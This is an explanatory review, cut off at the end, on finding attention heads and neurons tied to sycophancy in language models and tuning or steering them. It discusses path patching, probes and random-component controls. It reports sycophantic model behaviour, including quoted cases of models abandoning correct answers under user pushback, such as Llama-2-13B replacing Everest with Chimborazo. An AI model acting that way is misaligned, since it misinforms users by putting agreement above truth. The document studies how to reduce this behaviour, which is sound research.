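# Choosing which model components to tune when reducing sycophancy

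## Sycophancy, model components and partial fine-tuning

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with the user even when it would otherwise answer differently. A model that answers a plain question correctly may answer it wrongly when the user voices a different view or a doubt. Developers can reduce this tendency by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight (learned number) in the network. Some researchers have instead adjusted only a few dozen attention heads, or a few per cent of the neurons, after ranking these parts by how closely each seems tied to sycophancy. Ranking the parts does not test the method's natural assumption that the place where a behaviour arises in a network is also a good place to change it.

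### Two tests and two scores

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) measured sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a text more when the user claimed to like it, gave up correct answers when challenged, shifted their answers towards the user's guess, and repeated the user's mistake when the user attributed a poem to the wrong poet. Much of the research on model components studies only how models give up correct answers and shift towards the user's guess, because researchers can check the model's answers in those cases against known correct ones.

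In a stated-opinion test, the user gives a wrong answer as their own view. Sixing Chen et al. (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, give the example of a four-choice science question whose correct option is (D), helium. The model picks helium when given only the question, but switches to (B), hydrogen, when the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)". Sharma and colleagues found that a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by up to 27% even when the user added "but I'm really not sure", with Llama 2 the worst affected.

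In a pushback test, the user doubts a correct answer without offering another. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (Wei Chen et al., 2024) includes a conversation in which Llama-2-13B-Chat correctly names Mount Everest as the world's highest mountain, at 8,848 metres. The user responds, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model replies that it made a "tiny mistake" and names Mount Chimborazo in Ecuador instead, giving its height as 6,310 metres.

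The two tests look alike, but under pushback the prompt contains no wrong answer for the model to adopt, so the model has to produce one itself. Sixing Chen et al. (2026) found that pushback involves a largely different set of attention heads from a stated opinion, which means that a ranking made with one test may not hold for the other. (A user who rejects an answer and proposes a replacement is stating an opinion, even though the exchange takes two turns.)

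Wei Chen et al. (2024), who introduced the method called pinpoint tuning, score pushback in two ways. Both scores count only the questions that the model answered correctly at first. *Confidence* is the percentage of those questions on which the model does not go on to admit a mistake. *Truthfulness* is the percentage on which it keeps the correct answer. A second model, Qwen-72B-Chat, judged whether a reply amounted to an admission. (One passage in the paper's appendix attaches the two labels the wrong way round, but the definitions and the tables agree.)

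Llama-2-13B-Chat scored 0.08% on confidence and 18.89% on truthfulness, conceding almost every time and abandoning 1,941 of 2,393 correct answers. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored only 4.69% on confidence but 63.58% on truthfulness, so it usually apologised and then gave the right answer anyway. Confidence therefore depends a good deal on how polite the model is, and truthfulness seems the better guide to whether a user ends up misinformed. Neither score penalises stubbornness, since a model that never conceded would get 100% on both. Wei Chen et al. partly guard against this by including training conversations in which the first answer is wrong and the assistant should apologise, and by reporting accuracy over all questions before and after the challenge.

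Sycophancy probably comes partly from training on human preferences. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from a preference dataset and found that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which response people preferred, although no single feature shifted the odds by more than about 6%. However, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that across three datasets the preferred responses were only somewhat more validating, ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

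### The parts that a tuner can choose from

The models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and maintain a running vector, the residual stream, at each token position. The network is a stack of layers, each containing a block of attention heads followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Every head and every MLP computes a vector from the current residual stream and adds it back to the stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out this description of the network in terms of the residual stream, and most work on components has adopted it.

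Attention heads move information between positions. Each head has four weight matrices: the query and key matrices determine which earlier positions the head draws on, and the value and output matrices determine what it carries over. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, the head's contribution at position *i* is

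$$\text{head}_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,x_j W_V W_O,\qquad a_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position *j*, $d_h$ is the size of the head's internal vectors, and the softmax turns raw scores into positive weights that sum to one. If the user has written "Are you sure?", a head whose query and key matrices give those words high scores will copy information from them to the position where the model is about to reply.

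An MLP consists of thousands of neurons and works on one position at a time. Each neuron compares the residual stream with a learned input pattern, passes the result through a non-linear function to get a single number, and adds a learned output vector scaled by that number. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) score the coordinates of the vector that enters the MLP and train the weights attached to the top-scoring coordinates, so their "neurons" are not quite what Ferrando and colleagues mean by the word.

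After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Because each component only adds to the stream, the logits can be split (leaving aside a normalisation step) into one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the original token. We can therefore measure how much a single head directly pushes the model towards "Apologies" and away from "Yes, I'm sure". This measure leaves out indirect effects. A head in an early layer also changes the input to later layers, and that effect may be larger.

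### Training some weights and freezing the rest

Fine-tuning is one of several ways to reduce sycophancy. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, also list rewording the prompt, changing the reward during training, and altering activations while the model runs. Each fine-tuning step runs an example through the network, measures the error, computes a gradient (the direction each weight should move to reduce the error) and moves the weights slightly. Freezing a weight means skipping that last operation for it. Wei Chen et al. (2024) switch off gradients for everything outside the chosen heads, while O'Brien and colleagues multiply the gradients by a mask of ones and zeros for much the same purpose.

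Frozen components still affect the model's answer. Their weights stay fixed, but their outputs can change when a tuned attention head in an earlier layer changes their inputs.

Wei Chen et al. train only a small share of each model's weights. In Llama-2-13B, they tune the query, key, value and output matrices of 64 heads, which is about 4% of the heads and 168 million of 13 billion weights. In Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B, groups of heads share their key and value matrices, so changing a shared matrix would also change unselected heads. In those models, they tune only the query and output matrices.

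The main reason to tune only some components is that fine-tuning on a narrow task often degrades abilities the model acquired in its original training, a problem usually called catastrophic forgetting (*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, 2026). The damage can be severe, but it evidently depends on the model. When Wei Chen et al. (2024) trained all of Mistral-7B's weights to resist pushback, its accuracy on StrategyQA, a reasoning benchmark, fell from 65.76% to 8.21%. Llama-2-70B dropped from 37.80% to 8.93% on HumanEval, a coding benchmark. The same training barely hurt Qwen-14B, which gained slightly on StrategyQA and lost 0.15 points on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems.

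Smaller updates generally change a model's other behavior less. Wei Chen et al. compared each tuned model's next-token predictions with the original's on ordinary web text. For Llama-2-13B, the divergence was 0.0476 after full fine-tuning and 0.0026 after tuning 64 heads. Studies of other tasks found a similar pattern. *From Parameters to Data* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning cut a model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 74.23 to 56.34, and that the model forgot much less when the MLPs and 90% of the heads stayed frozen. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) reports that when models were taught new facts, their performance on old ones fell by 89% after full fine-tuning and by 11% after a sparse update. That sparse update used special memory layers designed for the purpose, so the result is better evidence for small updates in general than for tuning a few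 ordinary heads.

A model can keep its general abilities after tuning even if nobody picked the right heads. In Wei Chen et al.'s comparison, LoRA, a popular method that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights alone, preserved general ability about as well as pinpoint tuning, without any search for components tied to sycophancy. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting* reduces forgetting by adjusting the learning rate, the size of each training step. If a tuned model can still do arithmetic, that helps its users, but it is weak evidence that the tuner found the components responsible for sycophancy.

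### Three claims about a component

Researchers often describe a head or neuron as "responsible" for sycophancy. O'Brien and colleagues use the word for neurons that they selected for *predicting* sycophancy and then trained, though they caution against confusing a better detector with a better remedy. The word can express any of three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

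The *information claim* is that a component carries information about sycophancy. Researchers test this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a label such as "sycophantic" from a component's activations, the numbers it produces as the model runs. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, probed every head in a Gemma-3 model and got high accuracy from only a small subset, mostly in the middle layers. They then tested separately whether intervening on such components changed the model's behaviour. This second test was necessary because a component can carry information that later parts of the model don't use.

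A probe can also detect the result of sycophancy instead of its source. Sixing Chen et al. (2026) describe a group of later heads that encode whichever answer the model is about to give. A probe can read the wrong answer from these heads very well when the model is about to agree with a user's wrong opinion, and it can read the correct answer just as well when the prompt contains no opinion. These heads carry answers in general, and the user's view reaches them from elsewhere in the model.

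The *causal claim* is that changing a component's activation changes the answer. Activation patching and ablation both test this. Activation patching replaces a component's output in one run with its output from another, for instance one without the user's opinion, and measures how far the answer moves. Ablation, or knockout, sets the output to zero or to an average. Wei Chen et al. (2024) ranked heads by path patching, a variant that isolates a head's direct effect on the output, and then knocked out the top-ranked heads one after another. The rate at which Llama-2-13B apologized when challenged fell from 100% to 18%. Sixing Chen et al. (2026) removed most sycophantic agreement from Llama-3.1-8B by ablating a small set of early heads. They trained no weights, so their results bear on the causal claim but do not settle which components to tune.

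The *training claim* is that training a component's weights reduces sycophancy more, or with less damage to the model's other abilities, than training other components would. Choosing which components to tune depends on this claim, which does not follow from the causal claim. All components add to the same residual stream, so training could make a head that played no part in sycophancy add a vector that cancels the unwanted signal. A head with a large causal effect might also be a poor choice if it has other functions. In Wei Chen et al.'s study, the top-ranked heads gave, on average, about half of their attention to parts of the conversation other than the user's challenge, which suggests that at least some of them have other functions.

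Only a training experiment can settle the matter. Comparing 64 selected heads with full fine-tuning changes both how many weights are trained and which ones. A random-component control separates these effects by applying the same training to an equally large set of components drawn at random. The random set should contain the same kind of component and get the same data, number of steps and learning rate. Several random sets are needed, since one may do well by chance. A stricter version would draw the random heads from the same layers as the selected ones, to check that the ranking has found particular heads and not just useful layers. The same control works for ablation, where it shows whether ablating the selected heads has more effect than ablating the same number of random heads.

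As a training control, Wei Chen et al. tuned five random draws of 64 heads in Llama-2-13B, which raised confidence from 0.08% to 60.11% on average. Tuning the selected heads raised it to 71.92%, and without the control, readers could have attributed that whole gain to good selection. O'Brien and colleagues compare their tuned neurons with an untrained model, two earlier methods and neurons chosen by a different probe, but list no randomly chosen neurons among their baselines.

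## Ranking attention heads by patching their activations

Wei Chen et al. (2024) chose the 64 heads they tuned in Llama-2-13B by measuring how much each head affects the model's reply to pushback. Their technique, path patching, comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 small, a much smaller model, picks the right name to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Sixing Chen et al. (2026) also patch heads, but with different prompts and a different score. They find that heads with large effects serve at least two different functions, which complicates using such a ranking to choose what to tune.

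### Swapping one head and freezing the others

Path patching starts with two prompts that differ as little as possible. In both, the model has already answered a question. The user then responds "I don't think that's right" in the reference prompt and "I do think that's right" in the counterfactual prompt. Wei Chen et al. run the model on both and store the output of every head. They then rerun the reference prompt, replacing one head's output with its output from the counterfactual prompt and keeping every other head at its stored output from the reference prompt.

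Freezing the other attention heads means that swapping one head's activations can affect the output only through paths that bypass those heads.

To measure the effect, Wei Chen et al. compare two possible ways for the reply to begin, one sycophantic (an apology) and one anti-sycophantic (standing by the answer):

$$F=\frac{y(\text{syc})}{y(\text{syc})+y(\text{anti})}$$

Here *y* is the model's score for each opening. A head's importance is the relative change in *F* caused by the swap, averaged over the sample conversations. Suppose the apology has a logit of 12 and the firm reply a logit of 8, so *F* = 12/20 = 0.60. If swapping a head moves the logits to 11 and 9, *F* drops to 0.55, a change of −8.3%. A large negative change means the head's normal output was pushing the model towards the apology.

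Llama-2-13B has 1,600 heads, so a full ranking takes 1,600 patched runs for every conversation. (Some researchers approximate the result with gradients to save time.)

### Logits, probabilities and first words

The example takes *y* to be a raw logit, but a ratio of raw logits is an awkward measure because a model's probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. In the sentence-completion task about Mary and John, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports an average difference of about 3.5 between the logits of the two names, which makes the right name about 33 times as probable as the wrong one ($e^{3.5}\approx 33$), whatever the two logits are. Adding 10 to every logit in the example changes no probabilities, but patching the head then moves *F* from 22/40 = 0.55 to 21/40 = 0.525, and the head's effect shrinks from −8.3% to −4.5%.

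A head can change this version of *F* without affecting the choice between the two openings. If a swap raises both logits by 2, from 12 and 8 to 14 and 10, *F* falls by 2.8% although the apology still leads by 4. These numbers are invented, and the size of the problem in practice depends on how large the real logits are, but it could change the ranking of the heads as well as the size of their measured effects.

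If *y* is a probability, *F* depends only on the gap *d* between the two logits:

$$F=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

The swap in the example then changes *F* from 0.982 to 0.881 (−10.3%), and adding 10 to every logit makes no difference. But the curve is nearly flat when the model strongly prefers one opening, so a swap that narrows the gap by 2 changes *F* by −43% if the gap was 2 and by −0.03% if it was 10. The average would therefore mostly reflect conversations in which the model was close to undecided. Anyone reproducing the ranking would need to check the paper's code to see which quantity *y* is.

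*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that probabilities can distort a component's effect. A component that adds 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. For exploratory work, the paper usually recommends the difference between two logits, which avoids this distortion. The choice of metric can matter a good deal. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched MLPs in GPT-2 XL to find where the model recalls facts, and used a ratio to measure how strongly the effect fell on the last token of the sentence's subject. For the same patches, the ratio was 4.33 with probabilities and 1.22 with logit differences.

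A better formula would still leave *F* dependent on the first word of the reply. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* includes a sycophantic reply that begins "You are absolutely correct", and a score comparing an apology with a firm "Yes" would not count this as giving in. The score could also count a reply as giving in when the model keeps its answer, since Mistral-7B usually apologised and then repeated the right answer. The ranking therefore seems best described as a list of heads that make the model *start* its reply with an apology. Many of them may also help to change the answer, but the score doesn't measure that.

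### The ranking and the knockout check

Wei Chen et al. found that only about 4% of the heads in Llama-2-13B had a noticeable effect. The two strongest changed *F* by only 5.1% and 3.8%, so no single head comes close to explaining why the model concedes almost every time.

Patching one head at a time cannot show what several heads do together. Two heads may duplicate each other, so that swapping either has little effect but swapping both has a large one. Wei Chen et al. address this by knocking out the top-ranked heads cumulatively. The apology rate falls from 100% to 18%, which is good evidence that the list includes heads the model needs to apologise. An all-or-nothing measure such as the apology rate is appropriate for this check. *How to use and interpret activation patching* advises against such measures when searching for components but considers them suitable for confirming a result.

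However, the check shares the ranking's main weakness. Both measure apologies, so their agreement doesn't show whether the model kept its correct answers after the heads were knocked out. A knockout also removes everything a head does, so a model may stop apologising because it has become worse at writing replies in general. *Interpretability in the Wild*, which also combined path patching with knockouts, gives another reason for caution. The set of heads it identified failed the most demanding of the paper's own tests, even though the model was far smaller and the task much more narrowly defined.

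The sharp concentration of effects in a few heads may not carry over to newer models. *Attention Head 間の共有構造を考慮したグループ単位の介入による LLM の迎合現象抑制* (原, 吉丸 and 波多野, 2026), a Japanese conference paper without peer review, used path patching on four models and computed the kurtosis of the heads' effects, which is high when a few values lie far from the rest. The kurtosis was 670 for Llama-2-7B, 85 for Mistral-7B-v0.3, 72 for Llama-3-8B and 27 for Qwen-2.5-7B. In the last three models, groups of heads share their key and value matrices. The paper attributes the lower kurtosis to this sharing, which it says spreads the effect on sycophancy across the heads in a group, and it proposes patching and ranking whole groups.

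Sharing may well be part of the reason, but Llama-2-7B, the only model in the comparison without it, is also the oldest and was trained differently from the others. Even a kurtosis of 27 is far above the 3 of a bell curve, so some heads still stand out in Qwen. But the cut-off for choosing which heads to train becomes more arbitrary, because if effects decline gradually down the list, nothing in the ranking indicates that 4% is the right share.

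### Separating the opinion from the answer

A head might have a large effect on sycophancy because it carries the user's view, or because it writes out whatever answer the model is about to give. Sixing Chen et al. (2026) designed their experiment to distinguish these two cases. They used multiple-choice questions from 15 science, medicine and engineering subjects, and ended each prompt with the beginning of the model's reply, "I believe the answer is (". This avoids the problem with first words, because the next token is the letter of the answer.

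Each question appears in three versions, which they call runs. For the helium question, they are:

- In the *plain* run, the user gives no opinion, and the model answers (D), helium.
- In the *deceptive* run, the user favours (B), hydrogen, and the model switches to it.
- In the *label-swapped* run, the user gives no opinion, but the letters of the two options have traded places. Helium is now (B), and the model again answers (B), this time correctly.

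The model's answer letter changes from D to B in both the deceptive and the label-swapped run, but only the deceptive run contains an opinion. A head that matters in both runs is probably involved in giving answers of any kind, while one that matters only in the deceptive run is probably related to the opinion.

The experiment uses only questions that the model clearly knows. The model must answer correctly in the plain run and keep choosing the correct option when its letter or text is swapped with that of each wrong option. At least one stated opinion must also make the model prefer the wrong answer, which happened for 32.8% of the questions that Llama-3.1-8B knew. Where several wrong opinions worked, the researchers used the one with the strongest effect, so the results describe cases in which the model is easily swayed.

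Their score is based on the difference between two logits, that of the plain run's answer minus that of the changed answer. Writing Δ for this difference, and "target" for the deceptive or label-swapped run into which they patch, the *normalized logit difference* is

$$\bar{\Delta}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}}-\Delta_{\text{target}}}$$

Suppose the logit for (D) is 6 higher than the logit for (B) in the plain run and 2 lower in the deceptive run. If patching makes the two logits equal, the score is (0 + 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.25, so the patch has reversed a quarter of the change caused by the opinion. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means full recovery. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't affect the score, because the constant cancels in each difference.

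Sixing Chen et al. first patched the entire residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time, with activations from the plain run. In the label-swapped run, patching had almost no effect up to layer 16, then sharply restored the original answer from layer 17. In the deceptive run, recovery began at about layer 12. The last token's residual stream therefore contains information about the user's opinion several layers before it contains an answer.

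They call the earlier step *opinion registration* and the later one *answer retrieval*. A second method, the logit lens, supports the boundary between them. It applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, to see which answer the model would give if it stopped there. Up to layer 16, all four options stay near chance, even in the deceptive run, so whatever the model has registered by then is not yet in the form of an answer. The boundary barely depends on the choice of threshold. They found the same order of events in Mistral-7B, where retrieval starts after layer 17, and in Gemma-2-9B, where it starts after layer 27.

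### Opinion heads and answer retrieval heads

Patching heads one at a time revealed two groups. From layer 17 upwards, most heads with large effects in the deceptive run also had large effects in the label-swapped run, and the correlation between effects in the two runs was 0.85. Sixing Chen et al. call these *answer retrieval heads*. Up to layer 16, the correlation was only 0.26, and a small set of heads, the *opinion heads*, had a clear effect only in the deceptive run.

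Ranking heads by their effect on sycophancy can mislead, because answer retrieval heads also score highly. Patching them reduces agreement with the user only because they carry the answer, whatever it is. Training them to resist wrong opinions might change how the model answers questions in which nobody has stated an opinion. A high score in the deceptive run is not by itself evidence that a head is specific to sycophancy. Checking this with the label-swapped run takes fairly little compute.

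Probes support the distinction. The opinion heads strongly encode only the wrong answer, and only when the user has stated it. A further experiment suggests that they carry something closer to a pointer than to an answer. The researchers took a head's output from one trivia question and inserted it into the run for an unrelated question. With answer retrieval heads, this made the first question's wrong answer noticeably more likely. With opinion heads, the effect was about a fifth as large, as we would expect if their output means something like "the option the user named", which is of little use in a prompt where that option doesn't appear.

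If this account is right, path patching as Wei Chen et al. (2024) ran it would probably miss many opinion heads, because an opinion head works by changing what later heads retrieve, and path patching freezes those later heads. Sixing Chen et al. let the rest of the network respond to each patch, which is why the early heads show up in their results. 原 and colleagues' path-patching results fit this explanation, since the effects in all four models were concentrated in the middle and late layers. This is only an inference, because nobody seems to have run both methods on the same model with the same prompts. 原 and colleagues also tested replies to a user's objection, which may involve different heads.

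The opinion heads account for most of the sycophancy in these examples. When Sixing Chen et al. patched them one after another in Llama-3.1-8B, the first four cut the rate of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%, and adding more made little difference. The effect was spread over more heads in the other two models, where they patched up to twenty. The first ten reduced the rate to 18.6% in Mistral and 23.0% in Gemma, and the next ten reduced it to 13.1% in Gemma. All three models share keys and values among heads, so sharing by itself evidently doesn't prevent a few heads from having most of the effect, at least when the user states an opinion.

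Ablation had similar results. Setting a single opinion head to zero in Llama restored the correct answer in up to 44% of the deceptive runs and lowered accuracy in the plain runs by at most 6 percentage points. Zeroing the best single head in Mistral and in Gemma restored only 16.0% and 17.8%, and lowered plain accuracy by at most about 5 points. The joint ablation that removed most of the sycophancy in Llama left plain accuracy almost unchanged.

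For these cumulative ablations, Sixing Chen et al. ablated each head alone, added the resulting accuracies in the plain and deceptive runs, and ranked the heads by the total instead of using the patching order. They reason that the plain and deceptive runs differ only in the opinion, so patching exchanges only the part of a head's output that depends on the opinion. Ablation also removes the head's other functions, so it shows the effect of losing them. Someone choosing which heads to tune has reason to care about both. However, "plain accuracy" covers only multiple-choice science questions that the model already answered correctly, so removing a head that matters for writing code or following instructions could appear harmless.

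Sixing Chen et al. also compared the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with its base model. Seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late heads were the same in both. The late heads had almost identical effects in both models, but the ten strongest early heads in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model.

Part of that difference could be an artefact of selection, because heads chosen for being strong in one model will tend to look weaker in another. But across all the early heads, effects in the tuned model also rose with effects in the base model at a slope of 1.33, which is harder to explain that way. Instruction tuning seems to have amplified an existing mechanism. This makes the opinion heads a natural place to try to reverse the change, but it doesn't show that their own weights changed. A head's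 effect can also grow because earlier layers send it a stronger signal or because later heads make more use of its output.

### Stated opinions and pushback

A ranking is more useful if it holds for more than one way of phrasing a prompt. Sixing Chen et al. repeated the patching in Llama-3.1-8B with four other kinds of prompt and compared the effects of the early heads:

| Prompt | Compared with | Correlation | Shared heads in the two top tens |
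|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion on a trivia question with no answer options | One-turn opinion naming a letter | 0.85 | 8 |
| Opinion stated after the model has answered | One-turn opinion naming a letter | 0.73 | 8 |
| Opinion that describes an option without using its words | One-turn opinion naming a letter | 0.86 | 8 |
| Pushback ("Are you sure?") | Opinion stated after the model has answered | 0.27 | 4 |

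The first three rows suggest that the opinion heads do more than copy a letter or word from the prompt. In the third, the user describes hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element without naming it, so a head that only copies would have nothing to copy. The opinion heads also scored low on a standard test for such copying. A ranking made with one kind of stated opinion probably works for others, at least for factual questions.

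The ten strongest heads for pushback include only four of the ten strongest for stated opinions, even though the prompts are similar. In both cases the user begins with "I don't think that's right" and then either proposes an answer or asks whether the model is sure. Four is still more overlap than chance would produce, since two random draws of ten from the 544 heads in layers 0 to 16 would share about 0.2 heads on average. But someone who tuned only the ten strongest heads for stated opinions would miss six of the ten strongest for pushback.

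Some heads appear to work in opposite directions in the two tests. Restoring such a head's earlier output helps the correct answer under pushback (a positive score) but hurts it when the user proposes an answer (a negative score). Several of these heads strongly encode the correct answer after the pushback, and Sixing Chen et al. conclude that they suppress it. That is plausible given the patching result, but the probe alone would not establish it, because a head that supported the correct answer would encode it too.

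The choice of score matters again for heads of this kind. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, points out that a component may work by suppressing particular options, and that this effect is visible in the logits but can vanish in the probabilities, where suppressed options and merely ignored ones both end up near zero.

There is less evidence on pushback than on stated opinions. The heads for the two also largely differed in Mistral, but it gave way to pushback on only 10.7% of the questions it could answer, compared with 38.6% for Llama. Gemma did so on 0.8%, which left 12 usable examples, and the researchers did not attempt a ranking. The models in these experiments also responded to pushback by choosing among four letters, while Wei Chen et al. (2024) studied open replies and scored the apology. The two rankings could therefore differ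 even if both teams had used the same model.

A developer who wants to reduce both kinds of sycophancy would benefit from ranking the heads separately on each test, by their effect on the answer itself, before deciding which to train. A head that makes the correct answer more likely in one test and less likely in the other is risky to train, because training it on pushback alone could make the model more likely to adopt a wrong answer the user proposes.

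## Ranking heads, layers and neurons by probe accuracy

Probing takes much less compute than patching, which requires a separate run for every head in every conversation. Researchers run each example through the model once, store the output of every component, and train a probe on each component's outputs. They then rank the components by probe accuracy. Genadi and colleagues used such a ranking to choose which attention heads to steer, and O'Brien and colleagues used probes to choose which MLP weights to train.

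### One classifier per head

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, ranked heads this way to make a model more truthful. They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, and turned its sample answers into 5,918 question-answer pairs labelled true or false. They ran LLaMA-7B on each pair and recorded the output of all 1,024 heads at the last token. Each output is a vector *x* of 128 numbers, and each head gets its own probe:

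$$p(\text{true})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta\cdot x}}$$

Training adjusts the weights θ so that *p* is close to 1 for true answers and close to 0 for false ones. Li and colleagues trained the probes on four fifths of the pairs and scored each head by its probe's accuracy on the rest. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best, in layer 14, reached 83.3%.

Scoring on held-out examples matters because a probe with 128 weights can fit noise in its training data. Even a held-out score is inflated when it is the highest of many. If 1,000 heads carried no information and each were scored on 100 examples, the highest score would probably be about 66%. With the roughly 1,200 validation pairs in this experiment, it would be only about 55%, so chance does not explain the 83.3%.

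Held-out examples can also resemble the training examples too closely. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction in the residual stream that predicts whether a model will give way to pushback. They measured success by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Scored on its own training data, the direction reached 0.81 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.71 in Llama-3.2-1B. When they held out whole questions, the best scores were 0.58 and 0.55. The same procedure perfectly detected whether the prompt contained any pushback, so the method itself worked.

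They did not probe individual heads, and larger models may differ, but the result is a reason to check how a study splits its data. Li and colleagues describe a random split of question-answer pairs. With about seven pairs per question, the same question could easily appear on both sides of the split.

### From a ranking to an intervention

Li and colleagues steered the 48 highest-scoring heads by adding a fixed vector to each head's output while the model wrote its answer. They compared several directions for this vector, tuning the strength separately for each. Without steering, 30.5% of LLaMA-7B's answers were both truthful and informative. This rose to 31.2% with a random direction, 34.8% with the probe's own weights θ, and 42.3% with the difference between the average activations for true and false answers. A probe can evidently help find which heads to steer even when its weights aren't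 the best direction for steering them.

Steering only the 48 selected heads also helped, giving 42.3% compared with 35.4% for steering every head. The comparison did not include 48 random heads, so the gain may come from steering fewer heads rather than from how the probes ranked them.

Many of the probes may also have found the same signal. A single probe trained on the outputs of all heads reached 84.4% accuracy, only about one point more than the probe on the best head. The top 48 heads could therefore include many near-duplicates and leave out heads with lower probe accuracy that carry different information.

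*LoFiT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) compared heads selected by probe accuracy with random heads. Instead of using fixed steering vectors, it froze the model's weights and learned an offset vector for each of about 3% of the heads. Across three models and three tasks (TruthfulQA and two reasoning tests), probe-selected heads averaged 71.9% and random heads 69.4%, but random heads did better in all three models on a test of reasoning about family relationships.

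Choosing whole layers by probe accuracy averaged about 67%, which is worse than choosing heads at random. The best method in the comparison, at 73.4%, briefly trained a scaling factor for every head and kept the heads with the largest factors, without using probes. Probe accuracy seems to give some information about where training will work, but not much. None of these tasks measured sycophancy.

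Probing does not always produce a short list. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) probed the 960 heads of DeepSeek-7B-Chat for information about whether the model's confidence in an answer was justified. It took 526 heads to account for 80% of the total signal.

### Heads that predict a reversal

Genadi and colleagues applied the method to pushback. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B the TruthfulQA questions, expressed doubt about each answer, and had GPT-4o grade the first and second answers. Gemma changed 21% of its answers from correct to incorrect and 11% from incorrect to correct. The study's *sycophancy rate* is the share of initially correct answers that became incorrect, so an apology followed by the right answer doesn't count as sycophancy.

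The probes learned to distinguish conversations in which the model abandoned a correct answer from ones in which it kept it. In Gemma, they reached 99.6% accuracy on the residual stream at layer 15 and 97.3% on the MLP output at about layer 10. Accuracy was already high in the early layers. Only a few attention heads in the middle layers did well, and the gap between them and the other heads was even wider in Llama.

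Probe accuracy was not a reliable guide to where to intervene. Probes were accurate on the residual stream and MLPs, but these were not good places to steer. The table gives the sycophancy rate after each intervention.

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Heads, probe direction | 34.4% | 25.0% |
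| MLP, probe direction | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Of these interventions, only steering the heads helped in both models. Stronger steering of the heads reduced reversals fairly steadily, while stronger steering of the MLPs or residual stream had erratic effects. When Genadi and colleagues steered four MLP layers of Llama at once, its accuracy on first answers dropped from 51.8% to 41.5%, and some outputs became incoherent.

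The improvement is much more convincing in Llama than in Gemma. Nearly all the reported percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. If that is right, steering reduced Gemma's reversals from 35 of 86 correct first answers to 31 of 90, which could easily be chance. Llama's reversals fell from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84, which is unlikely to be chance. But steering in a random direction also lowered Llama's rate by 9 points, about a third of the full effect, so part of the benefit came from disturbing these heads, regardless of direction.

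Gemma's accuracy after pushback rose by 11 points, from 42.6% to 53.6%. Combined with the sycophancy rates, this implies that about 5 of those points came from correct answers the model kept and the other 6 from wrong answers it corrected. Correcting wrong answers is good for users, but it is not the effect the probes were meant to target. In Llama, the 12-point gain came entirely from keeping correct answers.

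The steering vectors transferred only partly to other benchmarks. On MMLU, the sycophancy rate fell from 52.0% to 44.4% in Gemma and from 63.9% to 58.8% in Llama. On ARC, a set of science questions, it fell from 53.4% to 46.7% in Llama but only from 52.4% to 51.5% in Gemma. For Llama on MMLU, the instruction to stay truthful did slightly better than steering.

Selecting heads by probe has also had mixed results against sycophancy on another test. *LocUS* (Tallini, Basile and colleagues, 2026) used Inference-Time Intervention, which selects heads this way, as a baseline. It lowered the sycophancy score from 66.5 to 58.5 in Mistral-7B and from 57.0 to 37.4 in DeepSeek-7B, but raised it from 80.9 to 82.1 in Llama-8B. The other methods tested hardly helped Llama-8B either, so the ranking may not be the cause.

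Genadi and colleagues report no test of steering random heads. Their random-direction control steers the same kind of component along a different vector, so it supports the claim that the direction matters. It can't show whether the highest-ranked heads were better targets than an equal number of random heads, each steered along its own probe direction. That comparison is more important for choosing which heads to tune.

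### What the probes may have detected

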